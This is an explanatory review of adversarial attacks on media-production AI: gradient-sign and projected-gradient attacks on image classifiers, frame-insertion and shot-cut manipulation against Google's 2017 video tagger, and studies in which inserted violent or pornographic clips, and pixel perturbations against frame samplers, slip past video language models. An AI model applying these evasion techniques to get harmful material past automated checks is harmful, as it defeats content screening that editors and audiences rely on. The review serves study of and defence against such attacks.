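# Adversarial attacks on the vision, speech and language models used in media production

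## How media organisations use these models, and what an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph or a sound recording, that someone has deliberately changed so that a machine-learning model makes a mistake while a person still perceives the original content. The term comes from 2013 research on image recognition. Researchers have since attacked models that transcribe speech, identify music, describe video and translate text. Broadcasters, studios and online platforms use all these types of model, and much of the material they process comes from people they do not know.

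Such attacks happen after a model has been trained. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, call them evasion attacks and distinguish them from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself. An evasion attacker changes only the model's input, so anyone who can send a video file to a newsroom can attempt such an attack.

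### One clip from arrival to archive

Suppose a viewer in Portugal films a flooded bridge on a phone and uploads the file to a foreign broadcaster. Software first splits the video into shots by comparing neighbouring frames and marking a cut where they differ sharply. It can do this with a small neural network or a much simpler measure of colour difference. An image or video classifier then tags each shot. It takes the pixel values of one or more frames and returns a score for every label on a fixed list, such as bridge, river or rescue boat. Archive staff will later search by these tags, so a wrong one can make a clip very hard to find.

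A speech recognition model turns the soundtrack into text. Many current ones have an encoder that converts the sound into lists of numbers and a decoder that writes the transcript piece by piece, each piece depending on the ones before it. A translation model also converts one sequence into another, in this case the Portuguese transcript into English subtitles. A language model then drafts a summary from the transcript, the tags and anything else the newsroom attaches, such as an agency report or web pages. The language model also receives its instructions as text, which makes prompt injection possible, where the model follows text or speech in that material as an instruction.

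The clip goes through two more checks before broadcast. One uses a deepfake detector, which is also a classifier, usually with only two labels, genuine and manipulated. An editor or an automatic rule compares its score with a threshold. The other is a rights check on the song playing on a shop radio in the background. A matching system computes a compact fingerprint of the sound and looks for the nearest entry in a database of registered recordings. The clip then goes into the archive with its tags, transcript and summary, including any errors in them.

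The uploader chooses every pixel and sound sample in the file, and so directly controls the input to the tagger, the speech recogniser, the detector and the rights check. Agency feeds have normally passed somebody else's checks, though the agency may have taken its pictures from an equally anonymous person's phone. Web pages reach only the language model. The translation model in this chain works from the transcript and receives nothing directly from outside, but anyone who can manipulate the transcript can also manipulate the subtitles and the summary.

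Public evidence that broadcasters run such a chain is uneven. In 2025 SMPTE, an engineering society that sets technical standards for film and television, revised its report on artificial intelligence with the European Broadcasting Union and the Entertainment Technology Center. According to NewscastStudio's *SMPTE report examines artificial intelligence’s growing role in media workflows*, the 54-page report gives security advice and covers metadata generation, automated content production, audience analytics, recommendation, and sports production in which algorithms recognise game situations and generate highlights. People from the BBC, ITV, France Télévisions, RAI and Netflix contributed. The report is decent evidence of what engineers at large broadcasters regard as current applications, but it doesn't show how many hours of output pass through them.

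The evidence for the language steps is thinner. In TV Technology's *AI Is Becoming the Operating Layer for Media and Entertainment*, Einat Kahana of the vendor Viaccess-Orca lists tagging, transcript generation, automated compliance checks, translation and subtitling as established uses, and mentions that NBC Universal produced millions of personalised Olympic recaps. Kahana's company has a commercial interest in the subject, and the article has no counts of its own for transcription or translation. Neither article describes a broadcaster that uses a deepfake detector, a music-matching system or a language model that summarises news text. Kahana does report that France Télévisions and ARD make daily use of C2PA, a standard that attaches a cryptographically signed record of a file's origin and edits. Unlike a deepfake detector, C2PA uses no learned model to verify the signature. It also does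 little to help authenticate the flooded bridge if the phone never signed the file, or if an app removed the record before the file arrived.

### The formal definition and the size limit

A computer holds the clip as numbers. A colour frame scaled to 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 of them, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. Write x for this list of numbers, f for the model and f(x) for its output. In a targeted attack the attacker chooses an output y\* and looks for a changed input x′ such that

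f(x′) = y\*  and  ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

An untargeted attack only has to cause an error, so f(x′) ≠ f(x) replaces the first condition, assuming the model was right about the original. The perturbation is x′ − x, the bars denote its size, and ε (epsilon) is the limit on that size.

Researchers mostly measure the size of a change in one of two ways. The Euclidean norm, ‖·‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The maximum norm, ‖·‖∞, is the largest change to any single number. With a limit of 4/255 on the maximum norm, the attacker may alter every colour value in the frame, but none by more than four of the 256 levels that an ordinary image file can store.

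The limit is a substitute for judging whether a person would still perceive the same content, which no formula does. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, say that they choose the set of allowed perturbations to capture perceptual similarity, and they leave better measures of similarity to future research. The limit can be too loose. They point out that if it exceeds half the brightness range, an attacker can turn any picture into uniform grey, and then no classifier could be right. It can also be too strict, since a small station logo in the corner of a frame exceeds almost any limit on the maximum norm but leaves the content obvious.

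Papers that fix the limit ε in advance often report two figures. The success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after an attacker has done its best within that limit. Both depend on the attack as well as the model, so high robust accuracy may only mean that the testers used a weak attack.

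### The gradient-sign step and projected gradient descent

An attacker can find an adversarial example using the same mathematics that trains the model. Training uses a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss, which is how fast the loss rises or falls as each weight changes. The same algorithm can compute the gradient with respect to the input, which shows whether slightly increasing each of the 150,528 input numbers would raise or lower the loss.

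Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed keeping only the signs of this gradient and moving every number by the full ε in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ is the model's weights and y is the correct label. They called this the fast gradient sign method. It needs one gradient computation and no search. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

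It may seem odd that a barely visible step should matter at all. Goodfellow and colleagues explained it with a linear model, one that multiplies each input by a weight and adds the products up to a score. If there are n inputs and the weights have a mean absolute value of m, a step of ε along the signs of the weights raises the score by ε × m × n. With the 150,528 inputs of a colour frame, a mean absolute weight of 0.01 and a change of 0.007 per input, that is

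0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 10.5

Each input, on a scale from 0 to 1, has changed by less than 1% of that range. But if the score is the logarithm of the odds in a model with two labels, increasing it by 10.5, from −5 to 5.5, raises a label's probability from 0.7% to 99.6%.

Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its contributions mostly cancel. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and each input goes up or down by 0.007 at random, the typical shift is ε × m × √n, or about 0.03. The deliberate perturbation produces a shift nearly 390 times as large. A model can therefore handle grain, hiss and poor lighting well and still fail against a change that is much harder to notice. Good performance on noisy material is weak evidence of resistance to attack.

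Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are nearly so, because designers choose components that behave linearly to make training easier. They took the success of their method, which needs little computation, as evidence. A network built from the usual components divides the space of inputs into regions and is exactly linear only within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an ordinary input and its gradient-sign counterpart lie in different regions, and that the path between them is significantly more non-linear than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that the basic assumption of the linear explanation is false. The slope need not change much at each boundary, so the arithmetic above may still be a rough picture of how small changes add up, but the linear explanation is in doubt as a full theory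 of why deep networks fail.

If the loss curves, a single long step can miss. Projected gradient descent repeats the gradient-sign step on a smaller scale:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)))

L is the loss again, and α is the length of one step. The attacker computes a fresh gradient at each new point. The projection, Π, then returns any number that has moved more than ε from its original value to within that limit. In one set-up, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of two brightness levels each under a limit of eight, so without the projection the changes could have exceeded the limit. They also began each run from a random point within the limit. After 100,000 restarts on single images, the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better. The conjecture rested on experiments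 with two small image collections, not a proof, but projected gradient descent became a common benchmark for attacks in which the tester has the model's weights.

### The image-recognition baseline

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Reversing the definition above, they fixed the wrong label and looked for the smallest perturbation that would produce it while keeping every pixel in its valid range. Because an exact solution is hard to compute, they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the wrong label, and searched for the weighting at which the label flipped. They made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, classify a series of pictures as "ostrich". Across 64 examples, the average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 256 brightness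 levels.

One network trained on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, misclassified 1.64% of ordinary test digits. Adversarial perturbations with an average size of 0.058 reduced its accuracy on the training digits to zero, whereas random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors.

They also discovered transfer, in which an adversarial example made against one model also fools another. They made examples against each of six digit-recognition models and tested them on the other five. Error rates varied widely, from 2% to 87.1%. Between two similar networks with two hidden layers each, the rate was 6.6% in one direction and 20.3% in the other.

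The best-known picture in the field comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who altered a photograph of a panda with one gradient-sign step (ε = 0.007) against the classifier GoogLeNet. The classifier labelled the photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence before the change and "gibbon" with 99.3% after it, figures reprinted in an overview for radiologists, *Convolutional neural networks*. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) notes that the change is too small to store in a standard PNG image with eight bits per colour. The picture therefore shows how the network responds to a tiny change, but not that an attacker could have uploaded the altered panda. Larger limits, such as the 4/255 now usual for photographs, allow changes that survive saving, though lossy compression is a harder test.

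On the MNIST test set, the method used ε = 0.25, a larger limit suited to digits that are practically black and white. One type of network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers. Goodfellow and colleagues then added adversarial examples to the training data, a defence called adversarial training, and the error rate fell to 17.9%. When they trained with random noise instead of deliberate perturbations, the error rate stayed at 86% or more.

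That 17.9% looked better than it was, because the test used the same one-step attack as the training. Mądry and colleagues found that at large limits a network can learn to handle gradient-sign examples and show no resistance at all to projected gradient descent. Their remedy was to state the whole aim as a contest:

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attack, which searches for the perturbation δ with the highest loss. The outer part is training, which adjusts the weights θ to make that loss small. In practice, they ran projected gradient descent on each batch of training images and trained on the results. This worked well on digits, where accuracy was 98.8% without an attack and 89.3% under the strongest one they tried. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten categories, accuracy fell from 87.3% to 45.8% under attack.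 They called this resistance significant but "still far from satisfactory".

### What the attacker knows

The 45.8% figure comes from a white-box attack, in which the attacker can read the model's weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and see outputs. Vassilev and colleagues also describe gray-box attacks, which fall in between. In these, the attacker might know the model's design but not its weights. They see white-box attacks mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case, and black-box attacks as the most practical.

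How much access an attacker has to a newsroom's model depends on how the newsroom obtained it. If a broadcaster runs a model whose weights are public, any uploader can download the same weights and take as long as they need to prepare a file. A commercial tagging service lets outsiders submit queries and see scores, though it may charge for queries or limit their number. An internal tool that never returns a result to the uploader reveals even less, so the attacker must rely mainly on transfer, which means preparing a file that fools a substitute model and submitting it in the hope that it also fools the hidden one.

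Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests show how much protection a network gets from keeping its weights secret. The researchers attacked the same network with adversarial examples from different sources. Its accuracy was 50.0% against examples made with its own weights, using seven steps of projected gradient descent. Accuracy was 64.2% against examples made on a separately trained copy, and 86.0%, almost as high as without any attack, against examples made on a copy with ordinary training. The network had been hardened by adversarial training, so these results don't directly measure how well secrecy would protect the unhardened models that a company may well buy.

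A universal perturbation is one fixed change that works on many different inputs. The attacker looks for a single δ within the limit such that f(x + δ) is wrong for most x. This matters most for live material, because an attacker can prepare a fixed sound in advance but can't tailor one to a sentence that nobody has spoken yet. An attacker with white-box access can also compute a universal perturbation from one model's weights, then reuse it on recordings that were not part of the computation.

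### Where image models stand in 2025 and 2026

Hardened image classifiers are usually compared on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. In April 2026 its leading CIFAR-10 model had an accuracy of 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under attack. The second figure is a large improvement on the 45.8% of 2017, though the comparison is rough because the two tests used different attacks.

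CIFAR-10 pictures are too small and cover too few categories to resemble news footage. ImageNet is closer, with full-size photographs in 1,000 categories. The most robust ImageNet model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) correctly labels 78.80% of unaltered images, but only 62.12% when an attacker may shift each colour value by up to 4/255 of its range.

| Model and data | Limit (maximum norm) | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy under attack |
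|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, MNIST (Mądry and colleagues) | 0.3 | 99.2% | 6.4% (one gradient-sign step) |
| Adversarial training, MNIST (Mądry and colleagues) | 0.3 | 98.8% | 89.3% (projected gradient descent) |
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 (Mądry and colleagues) | 8/255 | 87.3% | 45.8% (projected gradient descent) |
| Leading model in April 2026, CIFAR-10 (RobustBench) | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% (AutoAttack) |
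| Most robust listed model, ImageNet (Bunzel) | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% (AutoAttack) |

Bunzel's main concern is that robust models are less accurate on clean images. The best ordinary ImageNet classifier in his comparison reaches 91.0% on these images, 12.2 percentage points more than the most robust one. When he compares each of the 30 robust ImageNet models with an ordinary model of the same design, the average loss is still 8.5 points. An archive that tags thousands of hours of clean footage might decline to use a robust model, because it would lose accuracy every day to protect against an attack that it may never see.

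The newest model in Bunzel's comparison dates from 2024, so "the state of the art in 2026" is in effect two years old. Standard attacks can also make a defence look stronger than it is. RobustBench lists one CIFAR-10 model, built with an add-on called MeanSparse, at 75.28% under AutoAttack but at 73.10% under an attack better suited to it, and the model lost the lead as a result. Bunzel's leading ImageNet model uses the same add-on, so its score of 62.12% may also be somewhat high.

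Robust accuracy also covers only changes within the limit. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, took four hardened ImageNet classifiers with robust accuracies between 42.2% and 62.3%. They generated 1,008 images on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time, while the majority view of other participants predicted those choices with at least 85% accuracy. The average over each pair of classifiers had to be 50%, because a person choosing between their two labels always agrees with exactly one of them. A fairer comparison comes from 17 other robust models that had no part in making the images. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the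 time. A model can therefore pass the ε test and still sort ambiguous pictures differently from the people who rely on it.

### From pixels to sound, text and whole sentences

Vassilev and colleagues note that image attacks have the advantage of working in a continuous domain, where gradient methods apply directly. An image file has only 256 levels per colour, but the steps are small enough that an attacker can treat the values as continuous and round them at the end.

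A 16-bit audio recording is finer still, with 65,536 levels per sample. Speech recognition commonly works at 16,000 samples a second, so ten seconds of speech hold 160,000 numbers, slightly more than the colour frame in the example above. The reasoning about many tiny changes adding up should therefore apply to audio too, as should the gradient-sign step. A fixed size limit ε suits audio less well, because a faint hiss that is inaudible under a shouting crowd is easy to hear in a pause. This is one reason audio researchers often state the perturbation's loudness relative to the recording instead.

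Text is discrete, so no word lies 0.7% of the way from "bridge" to "river". A language model turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers, and an attacker with the weights can compute a gradient for that list. But a small step along the gradient normally ends at a point that corresponds to no word. Attackers have to search among possible replacements instead, such as misspellings, synonyms and look-alike characters from other alphabets. The size limit becomes a maximum number of edits, or a requirement that readers judge the meaning to be the same. Even one edit is visible, whereas a pixel change of 4/255 usually is not, so "imperceptible" has a weaker meaning for text, often only that a reader would not stop to question the edit.

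An ImageNet classifier returns one of 1,000 labels, while a speech recogniser or translation model returns a sequence of word pieces. With a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-piece sequences. In the formal definition, y\* is then an entire sentence, and a strict targeted attack succeeds only if every piece matches it. Since each piece depends on the ones before it, the attacker must control the model's output from start to finish. The same dependence helps an attacker who only wants to cause damage, because one early mistake can lead to more errors later in the sequence.

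An untargeted attack on a sequence also needs a better measure than right or wrong, since almost any long transcript contains a mistake even without an attack. Researchers use the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. It can exceed 100% if the model adds enough words. A rise from 5% to 15% is an annoyance for an archive search but may be serious in a court report. A missing "the" also raises the rate as much as a missing "not".

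### Three kinds of evidence

All the image results above came from research models and public image collections, not from newsrooms, and the researchers fed the altered pixel values directly into the network. When someone sends a clip to an archive, however, the phone compresses it, the upload service compresses it again, software resizes the frames, and the tagger may look at only one frame in 25. Each of these steps can weaken a perturbation. A person may also check the result before anything depends on it.

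The relevance of a published attack to media work therefore depends first on what the researchers attacked. The most direct evidence is a test on a system that media organisations or journalists use, such as a commercial tagging service or a detector. The result reflects any compression, thresholds and hidden settings in that system. But vendors replace their models, often without notice, so the result describes the product only as it was when tested.

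Tests that run a model many companies use on media recordings, such as a speech recogniser on real broadcast speech, are a step further away. The material is realistic and other researchers can repeat the work. But the tests don't show how a particular broadcaster has set up the model, including what filters the input passes through first and who handles the output.

Tests that use only research models and data are the most common kind. They can show that a weakness exists and why, and they let investigators change one thing at a time, as Mądry and colleagues did when they swapped the source of the adversarial examples. They are poor at predicting how often an attack would work on everyday uploads. An attack's failure in the laboratory is a better guide to real use, because a method that fails with full access to the model and no compression is unlikely to work better for an outside attacker.

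The kind of evidence for an attack is separate from how much the attacker knows about the model, though the two are easily confused. A white-box attack on real broadcast speech may be less worrying in practice than a black-box attack on a research model, if the broadcaster keeps its own model secret and the black-box method needs only a few queries.

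## Video tagging and summaries: Google's 2017 service and later video language models

The first public attack on a commercial video tagger inserted whole pictures rather than making faint changes to pixels. In early 2017 Google introduced its Cloud Video Intelligence service, which labelled a video as a whole, located the cuts between shots, and labelled each shot. *Deceiving Google's Cloud Video Intelligence API Built for Summarizing Videos* (Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran, 2017) reports that Google recommended the service to media organisations that wanted to build catalogues or manage footage sent in by the public. On 24 March 2017 the researchers inserted a still picture once every two seconds into three of Google's own sample videos. The service labelled each video as though it contained only the inserted picture.

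This is direct evidence by the standards set out above, because the attack was black-box and targeted a product on sale to media companies.

### Which frames the service read

A few months later, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) explained in *Attacking Automatic Video Analysis Algorithms* why so few pictures were enough. They first submitted the same video several times and got identical labels, confidence scores and cuts, so the service was not choosing frames at random.

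They then made a one-minute video in which every frame was the same picture of a building. The service returned labels such as "Building", "Facade" and "Classical architecture". In a second version they replaced the first frame of every second with a picture of a car. All the labels were now about cars, including "Audi" and "Luxury vehicle", although at 25 frames a second the building still filled 96% of the video. When they moved the car to the second frame of each second, or any later frame, every label was about buildings again.

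The simplest explanation is that the service used only the first frame of each second to choose labels. Hosseini and colleagues got the same result with videos that differed in content, length, frame rate, quality and compression format. The cut detector evidently used more frames than the labeller. The service reported 60 shots instead of one wherever the car appeared, but it labelled those shots as cars only when the car was in the first frame.

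Once the researchers knew how the service sampled frames, they could choose the labels it gave. They inserted each of four pictures (a car, a building, a plate of food and a laptop) into each of the three sample videos, once a second. In all 12 combinations, the top label matched the inserted picture, with a confidence of 95% to 99%. For the car, the label was "Audi" at 98% in all three videos. As in the earlier tests, inserting a picture every two seconds still changed the labels for the whole video. At lower rates, some videos received a mixture of true and false labels.

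Whether an editor would notice this is less certain. A single frame lasts 40 milliseconds at 25 frames a second, and the researchers relied on earlier findings that people need about 50 milliseconds to take in a picture. They report no test with viewers, and a person may well notice a flash every second without being able to say what it showed. In a subtler version, they blended the frame with the car picture in a ratio of three to one instead of replacing it, and the service still returned only labels for the car.

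In a footnote to the same paper, the researchers report that they also submitted videos made up of ordinary adversarial examples, which contain small calculated perturbations, and found that the service was "robust to this attack". They don't describe how they made the examples or how large the perturbations were, so the footnote is weak evidence that Google's image model was robust in general. They had no access to that model's weights and would have had to rely on attacks transferring from another model. The main weakness they exposed was in the step before the image model, which discarded 24 of every 25 frames in a predictable way.

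However, the image model was vulnerable to altered pixels. Setting 5% of the colour values in the first frame of each second to the minimum or maximum made the service return irrelevant labels. Adding this speckled noise requires no knowledge of the model, but the attack is untargeted and changes the affected values by far more than the limits of 4/255 or 8/255 common in image research.

The service also returned the same labels for videos with identical pictures but different soundtracks. An archive that relied on it would have had no tags for anything that was only spoken.

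### Creating and removing cuts

A tagger that works shot by shot depends on finding the cuts. A common method counts how many pixels of each frame fall at each grey level, which gives a histogram, and compares the histograms of neighbouring frames. If Hₜ is the histogram of frame t, the difference is

vₜ = ‖Hₜ − Hₜ₋₁‖₁

that is, the sum of the absolute changes across all grey levels. Movement within a shot changes the histogram only a little because most of the same objects remain in view. A cut to another scene usually changes it a lot.

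Hosseini and colleagues built a detector of this kind and marked a cut wherever v peaked above 30,000. Their frames normally had 300 × 500 = 150,000 pixels, which limited v to 300,000, ten times the threshold. Their detector found mostly the same cuts as Google's, so they could use it to prepare an adversarial video and expect the video to work on Google's system, without querying Google repeatedly.

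To remove a cut, they averaged the frames on either side until the difference fell below their threshold, which turned the cut into a very short dissolve. When they did this at every cut in the three sample videos, Google's service reported each video as a single shot. To create a cut, they took a video of one repeated still picture and brightened a single frame by 10 of the 256 levels. The service reported a new shot at that frame. A still picture is the easiest case, because the normal difference between its frames is zero and any uniform shift in brightness moves the whole histogram. In handheld footage of the flooded bridge, the same shift would have to stand out against constant movement.

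Both changes damage an archive index without altering what a viewer understands. If the service merges an interview and the flood footage after it into one shot, a single set of labels covers both, and a search for the flood may lead to the start of the interview. Legitimate editing can cause similar problems, since dissolves are an ordinary way to join two shots.

### Random sampling, and what happened to the service

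The proposed remedy was to sample frames at random positions, still at a rate of one per second. If an attacker replaces one frame in 25, each sampled frame then has a 4% chance of showing the inserted picture. Over a minute of video, an average of 2.4 of the 60 sampled frames would show it, too few to dominate the labels.

Hosseini and colleagues could not change Google's software to sample frames at random, so they simulated this by placing the false picture at random positions in a video while the service still sampled at fixed ones. Even when they replaced two frames per second, the labels stayed mostly the same as for the original video, and none described the inserted picture. For detecting cuts, they suggested random sampling at a higher rate, such as ten frames per second, but did not describe a test of it. They acknowledged that sampling fewer frames would miss short shots and locate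 cuts less precisely.

Random sampling prevents an attacker from predicting which frames the tagger will analyze, but it does not increase how often the tagger samples the video. If someone inserts a real four-second clip instead of isolated frames, the clip still makes up only a small part of the sample.

It is unclear whether Google ever adopted the remedy. Google Cloud's release notes for 8 October 2021 announced that a newer model would replace the shot-change detector within 90 days. That may have changed how the service responded to softened cuts, but the notes contain nothing about how the labeller chose frames. The 2017 results therefore describe the product as it was that spring. Its replacement matters more now, because Google is retiring the service. Google Cloud's *Video Intelligence API Deprecations* gives 14 September 2026 as the date support ended and 14 September 2027 as the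 shutdown date, and recommends that customers move to Google's Gemini models, which are general-purpose language models that also accept video.

### Clips that video language models leave out

A video language model answers questions about a video or summarises it in text. It first selects a few frames. An image encoder divides each frame into patches and converts them to lists of numbers called visual tokens. The model usually merges neighbouring tokens to save computation. It then converts the tokens into the form its language model uses for words, and the language model processes them together with the user's question.

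Cao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, tested what happens when someone adds violent, criminal or pornographic material to a harmless video. They used five openly available models and 200 videos from a public research collection, with ten harmful clips in each category. They added the clips in three ways: replacing four seconds of the video at a random point, playing the clip throughout in the bottom right corner at a fifth of the frame's width and height, and overlaying it on the whole video at 50% opacity.

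This attack differs from the usual adversarial example because the material was meant to be obvious to a viewer. The change has no small limit ε, and it alters the correct answer, but the model wrongly gives the same answer as before. The attackers sent no queries to the models and did not need their weights. The clips were ordinary footage, so a detector of synthetic video would have nothing to find.

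Cao and colleagues asked the model whether each altered video contained violence, crime or pornography. The omission rate is the percentage of videos for which the model answered no. The cells below give the rates they reported for the three categories, in that order.

| Model | Four-second clip | Corner picture | Overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B-Qwen2 | 100 / 85 / 100 | 100 / 95 / 74 | 92 / 68 / 87 |
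| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B-DPO | 100 / 100 / 100 | 97 / 74 / 41 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-32B-Qwen | 100 / 78 / 100 | 98 / 73 / 65 | 90 / 61 / 78 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 98 / 94 / 100 | 98 / 98 / 100 | 95 / 84 / 99 |
| ShareGPT4Video | 95 / 98 / 100 | 96 / 97 / 100 | 90 / 95 / 100 |

Each model missed between 93% and 100% of the four-second clips, averaged over the categories. The lowest miss rate in the table is 41%, for LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B-DPO on pornography in the corner of the frame. The same model missed the overlay every time.

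Cao and colleagues blame three features of the models. The first is sparse sampling. Many models take a small, fixed number of frames at regular intervals, so a short clip can fall between two of them.

The second is the merging of visual tokens. If a model takes N frames with P tokens each and the question has L tokens, the total must fit within the language model's limit B:

N · P + L ≤ B

With a 14 × 14 grid of 196 tokens per frame, 64 frames need 12,544 tokens, more than the 8,192 that an early version of GPT-4 accepted. A 7 × 7 grid reduces this to 3,136. But a picture in the corner, at a fifth of the frame's width and height, covers only 4% of its area, the equivalent of about two of the 49 remaining tokens, and merging tokens to shrink the grid may have mixed the picture with its surroundings.

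The third cause they name is that the language model gives too little weight to visual information when it writes its answer. To test this, they compared LLaVA-Video-7B-Qwen2 with its own image encoder, using 100 harmless and 100 altered videos per category. The two did about equally well on harmless videos, but the encoder recognised considerably more of the harmful ones. This suggests that information is lost after the encoder, but it doesn't show where, because the complete model also has to merge tokens, interpret a question and write an answer.

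### Sampling explains only part of the omission

Cao and colleagues illustrate the first cause with a two-minute video from which a model takes 16 frames. If these include the first and last frames, they are 120 / 15 = 8 seconds apart, so a four-second clip can fit between two of them. Because the clip is half as long as the interval, one placed at random should contain a sampled frame about half the time. (The exact figure is 48%, because the clip can't extend past either end of the video.) If the model recognised the material whenever it received such a frame, it would miss about half of the clips, far fewer than the 93% to 100% in the results.

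Video length doesn't fully account for the gap. The researchers give lengths for nine of their examples, from 1 minute 34 seconds to 2 minutes 39 seconds. With 16 frames, the chance of sampling a four-second clip would be about 64% in the shortest video and 38% in the longest. Some of the models also use more than 16 frames. The researchers list LLaVA-Video as using one frame a second, which would give it about four frames of every clip, yet its average omission rate was 95%.

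Cao, Song and colleagues later measured this more directly in a follow-up, *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models* (2025), which has since been updated with newer models. They counted how many frames of a four-second clip reached the model. With 32 evenly spaced frames, the average over 48 videos was 0.92. The videos lasted about 136 seconds, so the frames were about 4.4 seconds apart and the expected average was 4 / 4.4 ≈ 0.91. At that spacing a clip can hardly contain more than one sampled frame, so about 44 of the 48 clips probably contributed one each. In the paper's larger test with evenly spaced frames, six models missed between 93% and 99% of the clips. The clips in that test had a small pixel perturbation, but evenly spaced sampling does not depend on pixel values, so the perturbation could not have prevented the frames from being sampled.

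Most of these omissions therefore happened after a frame of the harmful clip had reached the model. One likely reason is dilution, since a single frame out of 32 supplies about 3% of the visual tokens and the question concerns the whole video. Cao and colleagues argue that detection depends on the proportion of harmful frames, not their number. If so, reading twice as many frames at regular intervals would help less than expected, because the number of harmless frames would double too.

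Dilution can't explain why models missed the overlay, which appeared in every frame and still went unreported in 61% to 100% of videos. *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the earlier study, distinguishes frames that a model never samples from frames that it samples but fails to use. The researchers tested eleven defences, designed to clean altered images, on attacks that had already succeeded. On average across all models and defences, the models detected 4.9% of the attacks meant to keep harmful frames out of the sample, and only 3.0% of those that put harmful material in every frame, where cleaning could do little because the material was already clear.

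Zhu and colleagues also tested reducing token merging or switching it off, for corner pictures and overlays with two of the defences. Detection rose from 4.8% to 11.0%, so merging contributes to the problem. But 89% of the videos still went undetected, so merging can't be the main cause in most of them, and Zhu and colleagues overstate the result when they say it confirms the cause of the lost evidence. The gains also varied widely. VideoLLaMA3's detection rate rose by 28 percentage points for pornography but fell by 4 points for violence. They expected models that had detected almost nothing to gain little, but LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B-DPO, which had the lowest average detection rate at 0.1%, gained 6.5 points on crime and 6.8 on pornography.

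### The question asked and the missing controls

The wording of the test may account for some of the omissions. Cao and colleagues describe the problem as summaries leaving out harmful scenes, but their main experiment asked a yes-or-no question. A model with a strong tendency to answer no would score close to 100% on omission whatever it was shown, and close to 100% on harmless videos as well. The natural control is to show each model the ten harmful clips on their own and count how often it answers yes.

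The closest test to this control covers only LLaVA-Video-7B-Qwen2, for which the researchers gradually enlarged the corner picture in 50 videos. The omission rate fell below 20% in all three categories when the picture reached half the frame's width and height, a quarter of its area. This model can therefore recognise and report the material, though its results for crime fluctuated even at larger sizes. Enlarging the picture up to 30% of the frame's width and height barely changed the results for VideoLLaMA2 and ShareGPT4Video. There is no full-size result for these two models, so it is unclear whether they would recognise the clips at all.

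A second useful control would be a conspicuous but harmless clip, such as four seconds of an elephant in a cookery programme. If the models missed the elephant too, the cause would be sampling and visual processing. If they reported it, safety training that discourages them from describing violence or sex might partly explain why they missed the other clips. This test would also be closer to archive work, where most searches are for ordinary people, places and objects. Cao and colleagues do not report one.

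In the follow-up, Cao and colleagues also asked models to describe or summarise the altered videos. Omission rates were generally as high as with the direct question, and often higher. A summary that skips four seconds of a two-minute video is not always wrong, because an editor who asks for three sentences expects the model to leave things out. Summaries therefore test perception less strictly than the direct question does, but they better reflect what a newsroom would receive.

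When models did correctly answer yes, their reasons were sometimes wrong. Cao and colleagues asked for the time and place of the harmful scene and a description of it. All nine of the answers they print give the wrong time range. For a video less than two minutes long, the model placed a theft at 59 minutes and described a woman in a hospital. An archive could not rely on such an answer to find the scene.

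The number of videos also makes the results look more precise than they are. Each rate comes from 200 videos, but these reuse only ten harmful clips per category. If two clips were unusually hard to recognise, they would affect about 40 of the 200 videos.

### Pixel perturbations and video compression

A video language model could avoid the sampling problem by using frames that fit the question. In prompt-guided sampling, a smaller model scores many candidate frames for relevance and passes the highest-scoring ones to the video language model. If an editor asks about violence, the violent frames should rank first. In the follow-up by Cao and colleagues, this method defeated most plain insertions. The average omission rate for a four-second clip was 16.7% with FRAG, a sampler that ranks by relevance alone, compared with about 90% for evenly spaced frames.

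A neural network produces the relevance score, so an attacker can lower it by perturbing pixels. Without access to the target, the researchers computed a perturbation of at most 8/255 on a publicly available scoring model and added it to the inserted clip. Average omission rose to between 84% and 97% across 18 combinations of sampler and language model. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect, consistent with the arithmetic for images above.

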